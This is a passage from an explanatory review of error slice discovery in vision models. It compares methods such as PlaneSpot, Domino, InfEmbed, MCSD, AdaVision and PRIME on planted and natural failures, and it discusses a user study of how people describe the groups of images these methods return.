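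Under this ranking, a cluster of 50 images with 40 errors scores 0.8 × 40 = 32, while a cluster of 10 images that are all errors scores 1 × 10 = 10.

The weight on confidence was 0.025, so going from no confidence to full confidence moves an image by only a fortieth of the map's width. Even so, adding the confidence coordinate raised the discovery rate from 0.57 to 0.95 on the models used for tuning. In a separate comparison, PlaneSpot's discovery rate was 0.85 with a two-dimensional map and 0.53 with a sixteen-dimensional one.

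### Results on shapes and on photographs

Plumb and colleagues compared PlaneSpot with Domino, Spotlight and Barlow. Barlow, which Singla and colleagues used to find the purses without buckles, splits images with a decision tree. The comparison covered 100 configurations, each a combination of a dataset, its planted slices and a trained network. Each method could return up to ten groups per configuration.

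The researchers then repeated the test on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The networks detected animals, vehicles or furniture, and the planted slices were categories such as "zebras" or "elephants with people". Because the task was harder, they lowered both thresholds from 0.8 to 0.5.

| Method | Discovery rate, shapes | False discovery rate, shapes | Discovery rate, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
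| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

On photographs, even the best method missed more than half of the planted slices under the looser thresholds. There is no COCO column for the false discovery rate because a network trained on photographs also has natural error slices that nobody has listed. The low rates on shapes therefore give little idea of how many false alarms a user would see on photographs.

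Spotlight did better than Domino on shapes and much worse on photographs, partly because of the embedding. Domino used CLIP, which may represent artificial shapes poorly. When the researchers gave Domino the classifier's own features instead, its discovery rate on shapes rose from 0.64 to 0.80. On photographs, though, Eyuboglu and colleagues had found that outside embeddings worked clearly better than the classifier's own. PlaneSpot's lead over Domino is less certain on COCO than on shapes, since both COCO figures have a standard error of 0.05. On a third collection, where the planted slices were kinds of bird, PlaneSpot scored 0.61 and Domino 0.57.

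### What made slices hard to find

All four methods found a smaller share of the slices when a network had two or three than when it had one, and they raised more false alarms. Domino's original test scored one slice at a time, so its results may be too optimistic for models with several weaknesses. Every method except Spotlight also found fewer slices as the definitions narrowed, going from five features to seven. Both patterns reappeared on COCO, where "elephants with people" was harder to find than "zebras".

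Every method had more trouble finding slices that depended on whether the square lay above or below the middle of the image than finding other slices. Results for Domino and Barlow, which use embeddings from other networks, generally varied more with the kind of feature defining a slice than results for Spotlight and PlaneSpot, which use the classifier's own embeddings.

Many of the misses came from merging slices. A group drawn half from one slice and half from another has a precision of 0.5 for each, so it belongs to neither, although every image in it is a real failure. Of the images in slices that PlaneSpot missed, 57% were in merged groups, compared with 33% to 39% for the other methods. The researchers looked at PlaneSpot's maps for ten of the worst cases and could easily see the slices as separate patches in eight, which means the clustering step had merged slices that the features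 kept apart.

A person looking at the map might therefore do better than the clustering. Plumb and colleagues tried this on several real classifiers, including one that recognises the tench, a freshwater fish. Earlier work had suggested that the classifier relied on the hands of people holding the fish, which implies an error slice of "tench without people holding them". The map pointed to a narrower group, tench underwater. The researchers then collected 40 new photographs of each kind from Google Images:

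| Description | Correct |
|---|---|
| Tench held by people | 40 of 40 |
| Tench in a net | 39 of 40 |
| Tench underwater | 35 of 40 |

The earlier description was too broad because it also covered the fish in the net, which nobody is holding either, and the classifier recognised nearly all of those. The evidence for "tench underwater" is modest, since it rests on five errors.

Each method also has a setting that strongly affects its results. Spotlight found 88% of the planted slices when its minimum group size was 1% or 2% of the data, but only about half at 0.5% or 4%. The 1% and 2% settings did equally well on average but differed in how well they found broad and narrow slices, so one setting may not suit all the slices in a model. The researchers chose the settings using 20 extra configurations whose slices they knew, which a developer can't do with a real model whose slices are unknown.

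### Do planted slices resemble natural ones?

Plumb and colleagues doubt this assumption. A real training set is unlikely to have the wrong label on every image in a slice. They mislabelled every image because milder methods often failed. When they mislabelled each image in a slice with a probability of 50%, the networks learned all the intended weaknesses in 36 of 50 configurations. At 30%, the networks did so in only five. Leaving the images out of training altogether worked in none, because the networks handled the missing combinations well anyway. On COCO, even mislabelling every image failed in 25 of the 90 configurations, which the researchers discarded.

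They also proposed a test that doesn't need planted slices. People describe the groups a method returns, and researchers check the descriptions on new images. Johnson and colleagues later used a similar test in their user study.

Another option is to start from natural errors and remove the ones nobody has explained. For *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected the mistakes that several object detectors and a segmentation model made on about 12,000 images. Three experts defined 21 error slices for detection, such as bicycles partly hidden by a person and dumpsters that look like trucks, and annotators spent 1,500 hours assigning mistakes to slices. The researchers then replaced every wrong prediction not assigned to a slice with the right answer, which made the experts' list complete.

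Their own discovery method has a language model propose descriptions and keeps a description if errors become more likely the better an object fits it. It returned 102 descriptions, of which 74% were related to a true slice. Together, the descriptions matched 90% of the true slices. However, the language model that helped propose the descriptions also judged the matches, and it accepted any relevant description. This benchmark has natural failures but, like Domino's, includes only those that someone could name.

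Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, estimate false alarms without a list of true slices. Their procedure, JANUS, tests yes/no properties written in advance, such as "the question is long". It keeps a property if the error rates of examples with and without it differ by more than chance would usually produce, then checks it on separate examples. They shuffled a language model's errors among the questions, so that any pattern JANUS found had to be false. JANUS still confirmed at least one pattern in 2.6% to 8.5% of the shuffled audits. Without the check on separate examples, the range was 9.9% to 23.0%.

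Because of this caution, JANUS confirmed a real 15-percentage-point difference less than 10% of the time in audits of 115 to 160 questions. It confirmed no patterns on two public benchmarks, but the model could still have moderate weaknesses there.

### Influence embeddings

The methods so far group errors whose inputs have similar representations in some network. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) group errors that are "wrong for the same reason", meaning that the same training examples affected them in similar ways.

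They rely on influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test example *z* would change if developers removed a training example *z*′ and retrained the model:

influence of *z*′ on *z* ≈ ∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

∇*L* is the gradient, a list of how strongly each of the model's parameters affects the loss on one example. *H* describes how the gradients change as the parameters change. Computing *H* in full is impractical for a large network, so the method, InfEmbed, uses an approximation that reduces each example to a list of 100 numbers. Multiplying two examples' lists position by position and adding the products gives the approximate influence of one example on the other. InfEmbed then runs k-means on these lists.

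The arithmetic is simpler if only the classifier's last layer counts. Two examples then have a similarity of

(*y* − *p*) · (*y*′ − *p*′) × (*x* · *x*′)

where *y* is the correct label written as ones and zeros, *p* is the list of predicted probabilities, and *x* is the example's features. Suppose a bird detector gives a probability of 10% to "bird" for two photographs that do contain birds. For both, *y* − *p* is (0.9, −0.9), so the first factor is 1.62. For one of these misses and a false alarm made with 90% confidence, it is −1.62. If the features are alike, the two misses attract each other and the false alarm is pushed away. Domino needs the weight gamma to get this effect, while here it follows from the formula.

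Wang and colleagues ran InfEmbed on their own version of SpotCheck, with four varying features instead of six to eight. Its discovery rate was 0.91, against 0.85 for PlaneSpot, but its false discovery rate was 0.15, against 0.07. The 0.06 gain in discovery rate is smaller than the stated uncertainty of 0.09 in InfEmbed's rate, so these figures do not establish that InfEmbed is better overall. The evidence from Domino's benchmark is stronger. InfEmbed had the higher precision-at-10 in eight of nine combinations of data and slice type, including 0.65 against 0.40 for rare slices in photographs.

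For a classifier that sorts news stories into four topics, nine groups contained 452 stories, of which the classifier got only 3% right. These groups covered about nine-tenths of its 475 errors, which is very high, but groups made up almost entirely of errors raise the same problem as the zebra photographs. In one group of 45 business stories, the classifier labelled every one "world", and Wang and colleagues suggest that country names misled it. Testing this would require checking all business stories that name a country, including those the classifier got right. Another group held technology stories classified as business, such as one about Intel's profits, and many of these may be mislabelled in the dataset.

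InfEmbed can also list a group's "opponents", the training examples that most increase its loss. In one experiment, the researchers added a tag, a stripe or a blur to all training X-rays from one age group and left the test X-rays unchanged. The worst group InfEmbed returned came from that age group, and about 80% of its opponents were altered X-rays, which revealed a cause that was not visible in the failed images.

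The groups may be harder to describe, however. On ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 classes, one group mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks. Its opponents all contained a clock hand, which looks somewhat like a thin snake. The errors may share a cause, but someone looking only at the group would struggle to find a common attribute. For this analysis, the researchers searched for opponents among the test images as a stand-in for the training set, so they did not trace the errors to training examples.

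Influence estimates are uncertain. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) cites earlier work in which the estimates disagreed with the results of retraining. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then checked whether influence scores picked out those sentences. The high-scoring sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or pattern. A developer who suspects certain opponents should therefore retrain without them before concluding that they are responsible.

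### Manifold compactness

Precision-at-10 and the discovery rate both need labelled slices. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, propose a measure of coherence that needs none. They link every example to its ten nearest neighbours in an embedding such as CLIP, and count the links that stay inside a group:

compactness = links from one member to another / number of members

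A score of 8 means that, on average, eight of a member's ten nearest neighbours are also in the group. Larger groups tend to score higher because they contain more possible neighbours, so scores are comparable only between groups of equal size.

As a check, the researchers compared broad categories with narrower ones inside them, assuming that the narrower ones are more coherent. In celebrity portraits, compactness was always higher for the narrower category. In samples of 150, for instance, it was 0.35 for blond people and 0.38 for blond women. Variance, a common measure of spread, sometimes gave the opposite result and was higher for blond men than for blond people in general.

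Their discovery method, MCSD, looks for the group that maximises a weighted sum of total loss and internal links, up to a maximum size. It needs only the loss on each example, so it also works for object detectors, which Domino and PlaneSpot can't handle. Yu and colleagues tested it on the 886 publicly available settings from Domino's benchmark, all of them photographs:

| Method | Precision-at-10, correlation | Rare | Mislabelled |
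|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Spotlight | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Domino | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| MCSD | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

PlaneSpot, the best of the four methods on SpotCheck, came last here. The benchmarks differ in their measures, images and ways of planting slices, so a method's rank on one is a poor guide to its rank on another. We also can't tell from these scores whether MCSD beats InfEmbed, because Domino scored 0.53 on rare slices here but 0.40 in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

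Ranking the four methods by compactness gave the same order as ranking them by precision-at-10, except that Domino and Spotlight swapped places on correlation slices. MCSD's lead in compactness is expected because the method maximises compactness. The measure also depends on the CLIP embedding, since a group is compact if CLIP places its members close together, whether or not a person can see what they share. A group that mixed snakes and clocks would probably score badly even if its errors had one cause.

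Compactness can be used to choose settings without known slices. Yu and colleagues ran MCSD on half of the validation data and applied the result to the other half. They considered only settings for which accuracy on the found group was at least 15 percentage points below overall accuracy, and kept the one with the highest compactness. They still chose the maximum group size from experience, although it had a large effect.

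On the celebrity portraits, MCSD found a group of blond people whose hair colour a classifier got right 34% of the time, compared with 76% for all blond people. The sampled images all showed men. Among non-blond people, it found a group that the researchers described as women in vintage-style photographs. They then added matching images to the training set and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on the worst annotated group rose from 37.8% to 59.8%, compared with 42.4% when they added the same number of random images.

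The extra photographs of blond men were chosen by their annotations, whether or not MCSD had returned them, so the improvement is some evidence that the description identifies a real weakness. The dataset has no annotation for vintage style, so the images added for that group were the ones MCSD had found. This leaves open whether the classifier does badly on other vintage-style photographs of women.

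## AdaVision: checking machine-written descriptions on new photographs

If a description names a real weakness, the model should also fail unusually often on new images that match it. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues ran this test in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2023), using captions from Domino and descriptions that people wrote with a tool called AdaVision.

### How a session works

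AdaVision has no fixed test set. It searches LAION-5B, a collection of several billion captioned images from the web, and a person steers the search:

1. The person picks a category, such as "broom", and types a description of one kind of picture. Gao and colleagues call this a topic.
2. AdaVision uses CLIP to retrieve images whose embeddings lie close to the topic, and shows them with the model's answers.
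3. The person marks a small number of the answers as right or wrong.
4. The next search favours images similar to those the model got wrong. The person looks for what they have in common and rewords the topic.
5. When a topic yields nothing new, the language model GPT-3 suggests others to try.

In an invented example, a tester starts with the topic "a broom in a kitchen". The classifier gets nearly every picture right but misses two in which the broom hangs on a wall. The next search returns more hanging brooms, so the tester changes the topic to "a broom hanging on a wall" and keeps it only if the classifier continues to fail.

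Domino adds its phrases at the end, so nobody compares a phrase with matching pictures that the model got right. An AdaVision user sees those pictures in every round. A user would probably drop "zebras with people", the useless description from the earlier example, during a session, because the model would get nine out of ten retrieved photographs right.

### The comparison with Domino

Gao and colleagues chose six ImageNet categories, including brooms, candles and wine bottles, and took 30 topics from each method. For each usable topic, they collected 50 matching photographs from the web. They tested two classifiers, ResNet-50 and the newer, much larger ViT-H/14. The table shows the results for ViT-H/14 and includes two versions of Domino that produce captions differently.

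| Photographs | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Web images matching a generic phrase for the category | 1.33% |
| ImageNet | 11.47% |
| Web images matching captions from Domino, version A | 8.60% |
| Web images matching captions from Domino, version B | 7.33% |
| Web images matching AdaVision topics | 28.47% |

Domino's captions passed against one reference set but not the other. They have a performance gap of six to seven percentage points relative to the generic phrase, so the pictures they describe are harder than the generic ones. The gap is negative relative to ImageNet, which means the classifier did better on the supposed weak spots than on ImageNet itself. AdaVision's topics have a positive gap in both comparisons, 27 points relative to the generic phrase and 17 relative to ImageNet.

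Neither reference is ideal. The generic phrase probably makes the task too easy, since CLIP ranks the most typical pictures of a broom first. The ImageNet photographs come from a different source, so their failure rate may differ from that of the web images for reasons unrelated to the captions. Randomly chosen web photographs of brooms would be a better reference, and their failure rate probably lies between 1.33% and 11.47%. Domino's captions might produce a higher or lower rate than that, but the difference is far smaller than the 20-point gap that Johnson and colleagues use as an example of a threshold.

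AdaVision also had advantages in this comparison. Its users kept topics because the classifier had failed on them, and they searched the same web collection that later supplied the test photographs, while Domino searched only ImageNet errors. Part of the difference may therefore reflect how well weaknesses found in ImageNet carry over to web photographs.

Choosing topics by their failures also favours some that did badly only by chance, but testing on new photographs corrects for this. The rate of 28.47% on those photographs is therefore good evidence that many of the topics describe real weaknesses, although it overstates how much better the method is.

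One of the paper's authors ran the sessions for candles and wine bottles, two of the six categories. Someone who helped build the tool may find failures faster than an ordinary engineer, so the average for newcomers could be lower.

### Captions that did not fit

Across both classifiers, 61.6% of the captions from version A of Domino and 33.3% of those from version B were left out of the test because they were nonsensical or missed the category. The failure rates in the table cover only the rest, roughly 10 to 16 captions per version for ViT-H/14. With so few, one or two unusually hard captions could move the average by several points, so we can't conclude anything from the difference between the two versions.

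Other researchers got similar captions. In *PRIME*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023) ran Domino on a classifier of 17 kinds of animal. The captions for groups of foxes included "a photo of the titanic sinking" and "a photo of oil shale", and one group of cats was captioned "a photo of two dogs". In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) applied Domino to a classifier's results on celebrity portraits. Domino found a group of 11,726 pictures with an error rate of 62%, compared with 1.5% on the data outside the five weakest groups, but its suggested captions for the group were "a photo of the vocalist person" and "a band photo of a person". Another group received the caption "kate moss photo of a person".

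Some of this nonsense probably comes from Domino's subtraction step, which in the earlier example favoured "a photo of a kitchen" for pictures taken inside cars. In *What could go wrong?*, Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024) propose a simple filter for a closely related method. They keep a phrase only if it also matches the group itself before subtraction. In the example, the kitchen phrase matches the group average at 0.40 and the steering-wheel phrase at 0.86, so a minimum of 0.5 would remove the kitchen phrase and keep the steering-wheel phrase.

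A sensible caption can still misidentify where a model fails. One of Domino's captions described a woman sitting in a chair and holding a broom. Matching photographs are easy to find, but the classifier failed on only 5 of 50 (10%). That result is compatible with a true failure rate of about 4% to 21%, so the slice could be somewhat harder than average, but a description of a serious weakness should have produced many more failures.

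Csurka and colleagues measure these two kinds of error separately. Their coverage ratio is the share of a group's images that a sentence fits, averaged over the sentences chosen for the group. Their hardness ratio is the share of those sentences whose performance gap exceeds a margin the user sets. "Zebras with people" has perfect coverage of its group but a hardness ratio of zero. The Titanic caption fails on coverage, regardless of its hardness.

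Rezaei and colleagues also checked Domino's captions on unseen images. They used CLIP to collect the test images closest to each caption and found that these were easier for the classifier than the groups Domino had originally returned. But for a caption such as "oil shale", the closest fox pictures are more or less arbitrary, so the result could reflect bad captions, bad matching or both.

Their own method, PRIME, first uses a tagging model to label every image with terms such as "grass" or "hang", then looks for combinations of tags on which accuracy is low. It measures accuracy on all the images with those tags, including those the classifier got right, so it cannot produce a description like "zebras with people". On the animal classifier, it found 132 combinations for which accuracy was at least 30 points below the overall accuracy for that animal. About 86% of them were still at least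 25 points below on unseen images from the same collection. For instance, the classifier recognised 86% of all apes but only 42% of those tagged "hang", "black" and "branch", and 41% of those with the same tags in the unseen images.

PRIME's descriptions therefore predicted failures on new images much better than Domino's did. Their test was easier than the one for AdaVision's topics, because the new images came from the same collection and the same tagging model decided which ones matched. Tags can also be ambiguous, since a fox picture tagged "white" may show a white fox or a white wall.

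### Letting models run the test

Generative models can supply the new images, which removes the need for a person to search the web. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, automated the whole procedure. An image generator produces many pictures of one category, a captioning model describes those that ResNet-50 misclassifies, and the generator turns the captions into new pictures. Shortening the captions to their most damaging part gave these results:

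| Category | Added description | Failure rate, category alone | Failure rate with description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | the background is green | 0.11% | 0.64% |
| Fly | it is on a flower | 0.48% | 4.11% |
| Crayfish | it is in a net | 0.93% | 6.31% |

The failure rates are low partly because the researchers left out confusions between closely related labels. All three descriptions are true in the sense that the model is several times more likely to fail on photographs that match them. They can also help explain why the model fails. The classifier mistook a fly for a bee about 500 times as often when the fly sat on a flower, presumably because bees in photographs often do. But it still avoided these serious errors on about 96% of flies on flowers. A developer who read only "fails on flies on flowers" would greatly overestimate the problem, so the description needs to be reported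 with its failure rate.

Generated images make it possible to measure errors too rare to estimate from an ordinary test set. Wiles and colleagues required 20 flies to be mistaken for bees before making an estimate. Without the flower, the generator had to produce roughly 1.4 million flies to reach that number, more than any ordinary test set contains. Similar failures occurred on real photographs from Google Image Search, so they were not merely a fault of the generator.

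A later system replaces the AdaVision user with a language model. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet tools for generating and editing images and asked it which attributes a vision model relies on. Once the agent reaches a conclusion, a second copy of the language model writes prompts for pictures with and without the attribute. If the vision model's scores for the two sets are too similar, the agent starts another round. In one run, the agent first concluded that a model gave higher scores to teddy bears in "educational settings". The highest scores came from pictures of children playing with the bear, so the agent revised its description. Most runs ended after two to four rounds.

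To test the agent, Li and colleagues built 130 models with planted preferences, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores to birds away from a beach. The agent's descriptions predicted the models' scores better than descriptions from a similar agent that did not check its conclusions. In a smaller test on models that needed two attributes together, the agent found both in 80% of cases, while the one without the check never did. When either attribute was enough, the agent found both in only 20% of cases, probably because it stopped after finding the first.

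On real models, the agent found that CLIP gives teachers higher scores when they are in classrooms, and that the object detector YOLOv8 gives pedestrians higher scores when they are at crosswalks. These score differences don't yet establish error slices, because a pedestrian away from a crosswalk may get a lower score and still be detected. Someone would have to count the misses in each setting to know whether the detector fails more often away from crosswalks.

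The captioning models used in the Domino comparison date from 2022, and there appears to be no published repeat with models from 2025 or 2026. Newer models would probably write far fewer nonsensical captions, but they would not necessarily find more real weaknesses, because even a perfect caption of the errors may fit just as many correct predictions. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an interactive tool for inspecting slices, mentions that summaries from captioning models tend to be general and miss the finer details of an error.

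The closest recent evidence comes from a method by Zhang and colleagues, which uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose descriptions and a smaller vision-language model to match them to images. They checked the descriptions on labelled benchmark images rather than on new photographs. Precision-at-10 was 0.62 for descriptions that Gemini wrote from only a summary of the task, 0.21 for descriptions based on image captions, and 0.73 for the two sets together. General knowledge of what makes images difficult therefore contributed more than information from the images, though the benchmark may favour such knowledge because experts defined its slices. Plausible descriptions still need checking. For example, the method rejected "very distant cars", which sounds like an obvious weakness for an object detector, because errors did not rise consistently as cars fitted the description better.

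### Repairing the described failures

Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned ViT-H/14 (continued its training) on photographs that matched AdaVision's failing topics, then measured its accuracy on other photographs of the same topics. As a control, they fine-tuned the classifier on generic photographs of the categories.

| Fine-tuning | Accuracy on the failing topics |
|---|---|
| None | 72.6% |
| Generic photographs | 82.5% |
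| Photographs matching the topics | 91.2% |

Accuracy rose by 18.6 points, but generic photographs alone raised it by 9.9, so more than half of the improvement did not require the descriptions. The other 8.7 points came from knowing the topics, and they are still useful to a developer because they cut the remaining errors in half.

Training on almost any kind of picture tends to improve a classifier on that kind, whether or not it was doing badly before, so the repair is limited evidence that the topics were real. The classifier's 72.6% accuracy before fine-tuning is stronger evidence, because it means the classifier failed on 27.4% of the described pictures, close to the 28.47% failure rate in the comparison with Domino.

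Fine-tuning also raised accuracy on failing topics it had not covered, from 61.0% to 74.7%. The topics may share a cause, or the classifier may have adapted to web photographs. Either way, a developer who fixes the listed topics may also fix some unlisted ones, although the classifier still failed about 25% of the time on the unlisted topics here.

Zhang and colleagues tried a similar repair on an object detector, using the description "bicycle partially occluded by a person". They measured average precision on bicycles, which reflects both misses and false alarms. Fine-tuning on all the training images with bicycles raised it from 27.2 to 28.6, and giving extra weight to images that fitted the description raised it to 33.6. The weighted version also used a different training procedure, designed to improve performance on a model's worst groups, so some of the gain may come from that. Repeating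 the weighted training with an irrelevant description would show how much.

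## A user study: can people say where a detector fails?

AdaVision's users wrote descriptions that held up on new photographs, but they could test and reword each one as they went. Most slice discovery methods only return a group of images, and a person has to decide what it means. Johnson and colleagues measured how often people get this right.

### The experiment

Johnson and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small image network, to detect objects in COCO photographs. They used 15% of the collection for training and kept 75% for testing, so that the discovery methods had plenty of images to search. They then picked five objects at random from those the network detected at least half the time: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. They counted a photograph as an error if the network missed the object in it. The researchers planted none of these errors.

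For each object, the study used the top four groups from Domino and the top four from PlaneSpot, the clustering method that did best on SpotCheck. It also used four groups of randomly chosen misses as a baseline. Three people described each of the 60 groups, which produced 180 descriptions.

The 15 participants were computer science students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or had worked in the field. Each described 12 groups without knowing which method had produced them. They first saw 40 random photographs of the object and the network's overall accuracy on that object. They then saw 20 photographs from the group, with the misses outlined in red. They wrote one description, marked the photographs that fitted it, and rated how hard the group was to describe.

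The instructions used tennis rackets as an example. A network detects 86.6% of rackets in photographs with people but only 41.2% in photographs without them, so "tennis rackets without people" describes a real weakness. The instructions warned against the description "small tennis rackets", because another reader could not tell which rackets count as small.

### How the researchers checked the descriptions

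Computing the exact performance gap would have meant looking through every photograph of the object for each description. Johnson and colleagues estimated it from two samples instead:

estimated gap = accuracy on 100 typical photographs of the object − accuracy on up to 40 photographs that match the description

The researchers used CLIP to find both samples. The typical photographs were the 100 closest to a plain phrase such as "a photo of broccoli". For the matching photographs, they looked through the 80 closest to the description and kept the first 40 that fitted it. They did this without knowing which method had produced the group, and they wrote down rules for unclear cases. For "people feeding a giraffe", a photograph had to show a person, and either the person had to be holding food or the giraffe had to have food in its mouth.

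The threshold for a correct description was 20 percentage points. The researchers found at least 15 matching photographs for 136 of the 180 descriptions and left out the other 44.

Suppose the network detected the giraffe in 28 of 40 feeding photographs, or 70% (an invented figure). In the study, it detected 98% of the giraffes in the typical sample, so the gap would be 28 points and the description would be correct. But it detected only 83% across all giraffe photographs in the test set. Measured against that figure, the gap would be 13 points and the same description would be wrong.

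Johnson and colleagues preferred the typical sample because CLIP tends to rank clear, unobstructed views first. If this makes the matching photographs too easy, a typical reference sample should be too easy in the same way. The correction varied greatly between objects: compared with photographs of the same object in general, typical ones were 30 points easier for broccoli and 12 points harder for skis. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with two other checks.

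### How many descriptions were correct

| Group shown to participants | Main check | Compared with all photographs of the object | With a different search for matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Random misses | 35% | 20% | 48% |

The order is the same in every column, and in each one only Domino is significantly better than random misses. In the main check, Domino remained significantly better when the researchers moved the threshold anywhere from 10 to 40 points. PlaneSpot was significantly better than random misses only at 30 points.

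Domino therefore helped people find real weaknesses, but their measured success rate depends heavily on how the descriptions are checked. The last column uses a search for photographs that fit the description better than they fit the object's name alone. In a trial with five descriptions, 75% of the photographs from this search matched, compared with 48% from the ordinary search. But the matching photographs were also harder for the network, which detected the object in 30% of them, compared with 47% of the matching photographs from the ordinary search. The choice of search alone changed accuracy by 17 points, nearly as much as the threshold for a correct description.

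The percentages also leave out descriptions with too few matching photographs. About 44 of Domino's 60 descriptions went through the main check, so the confirmed ones make up a little over half of all 60. The excluded descriptions were not necessarily wrong, since some may have described rare photographs and CLIP may have failed to find matches for others.

People who saw only random misses still wrote a correct description about a third of the time, so a developer can learn something about where a model fails by looking through 20 errors. Domino roughly doubled the success rate.

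### Coherence and correctness

Participants rated the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot as easier to describe than random misses. On average, about 13 of the 20 photographs matched the participant's description, compared with about 9 for random misses. Earlier papers had often treated this kind of coherence as evidence that a method works.

Within the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, however, the number of fitting photographs barely predicted whether a description was correct. Johnson and colleagues used a rank correlation, which is 0 when two quantities are unrelated and 1 when they always rise together. The number of fitting photographs had a correlation of 0.08 with the performance gap and 0.06 with whether the description passed the threshold. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions for the two methods.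 About 85 descriptions are too few to rule out a modest relationship, but a developer could not have picked out the correct ones by counting fitting photographs.

Coherence depends on how many of the group's photographs fit the description. Correctness depends on how many of the fitting photographs the model gets wrong, and most of those may lie outside the group. Suppose a collection has 1,000 giraffe photographs, the network misses the giraffe in 170 of them, and a method returns 20 of the misses. Two people write different descriptions:

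| Description | Fits the group | Fits the collection | Missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giraffes near trees | 18 of 20 | 600 | 102 | 83% |
| Giraffes seen from behind | 9 of 20 | 60 | 30 | 50% |

The network detects giraffes near trees just as well as giraffes in general. The group is full of trees because they are common in giraffe photographs and the method puts similar pictures together. The description of giraffes near trees fails for the same reason as "zebras with people" did. The description of giraffes from behind fits fewer than half of the group but has a gap of 33 points. Someone who picked the description that fits the group better would pick the wrong one.

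### Disagreement between readers

Three people described each of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. All three wrote equivalent descriptions for 25% of the groups, two of the three agreed for 45%, and all three differed for 30%. One group on which all three agreed was "broccoli on pizza".

The researchers measured agreement generously, counting two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators judged them so. Under this rule, 48 of the 120 pairs were equivalent. The annotators disagreed about 22 of those, so requiring both votes would have left 26.

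Three people can describe the same group differently and more than one can be right, because a model can be weak on several overlapping kinds of photograph. The instructions probably added to the disagreement. In an early trial, people could write what they liked and often named two patterns, such as "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal". The final study allowed only one pattern per group, so two people who noticed the same two patterns might have reported different ones. It therefore makes sense to have several people describe each group and to test all their descriptions, including those that only one person wrote.

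### Limits of the study

The study had fifteen students describe images of objects such as giraffes and broccoli, which is limited evidence about how doctors would do with X-rays. An expert might recognise a pattern that the students would miss, or explain a group with a familiar cause that has nothing to do with the errors. The network was also weak by current standards. It missed between 17% and 42% of the instances of each of the five objects, which left many errors for a method to group. A stronger detector would make fewer errors, and those errors may have less in common.

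The 136 descriptions are weaker statistical evidence than their number implies. Each method contributed only 20 groups, and three descriptions of the same group are not independent. One very clear group from Domino, for example, could add three correct answers.

The matching photographs also came from the test set that the methods had searched, so the check did not use strictly new data. Some of the misses that prompted a description could have counted in its favour. This matters most for narrow descriptions, where the original group makes up a large part of the matching photographs.

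### Why Domino's own captions did worse

The 73% figure seems hard to reconcile with the AdaVision paper, which found that photographs matching Domino's automatic captions were easier for a strong classifier than ordinary ImageNet photographs. The two studies differ in how they defined success, which model they tested and who wrote the descriptions.

Johnson and colleagues counted how many descriptions passed a threshold, while Gao and colleagues averaged the failure rate over all usable captions. An average can hide a few very good captions among many useless ones, but it also limits how many could have passed. To pass, a caption needed a gap of more than 20 points, which requires a failure rate above 20%. Version A of Domino averaged 8.6% on ViT-H/14, so at most 43% of its usable captions could have passed, even if the classifier never failed on the others. The difference in criteria therefore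 explains only part of the discrepancy.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the errors of very accurate models may have no common theme for a caption to express. But they also tested the weaker ResNet-50:

| Photographs | Failure rate of ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| Generic phrase for the category | 15.7% |
| Captions from Domino, version A | 20.4% |
| Captions from Domino, version B | 25.5% |
| AdaVision topics | 56.9% |

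The captions did little better on the weaker model, ResNet-50, where the photographs they describe were only 5 to 10 points harder than the generic ones. AdaVision's topics had a gap of 41 points on ResNet-50, even though its users had written them while testing ViT-H/14. ResNet-50 evidently had large weaknesses that people could describe but the captions missed.

Who writes the description probably matters most. Many of Domino's captions made no sense, while Johnson and colleagues' participants could compare a group with 40 ordinary photographs of the object. The participants also succeeded 35% of the time with random misses, which suggests that much of the 73% came from the people and the check rather than from Domino. However, neither study collected descriptions of the same groups from both people and a captioning model and tested them on the same photographs. For now, the evidence supports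 using Domino to choose which images to look at and having a person write and test the description.

### SemSlicer: collecting every example that fits

Several participants wanted to see more of the network's results than the 20 photographs on the screen, and one wanted to retrieve other photographs to judge a description. If a developer could collect every example that fits a description, judging it would no longer depend on which examples a search ranks first. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, which does this for text.

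Their running example is a classifier of toxic comments that seems to flag harmless comments about Muslims. A keyword search for "muslim" or "islam" would miss comments that refer to Saudi Arabia or to politics in Turkey. SemSlicer uses language models to decide which comments belong:

1. It turns the description into a question, such as "Is the text related to muslim?" A person or a language model can reword the question.
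2. It picks eight varied texts from the dataset, and a strong language model answers the question for each one. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo.
3. A smaller, cheaper model receives the question and the eight answered examples, then answers yes or no for every text in the dataset. Yang and colleagues used Flan-T5, which has 11 billion parameters.

The developer can then measure the classifier's accuracy on all the texts with a "yes", including those it got right.

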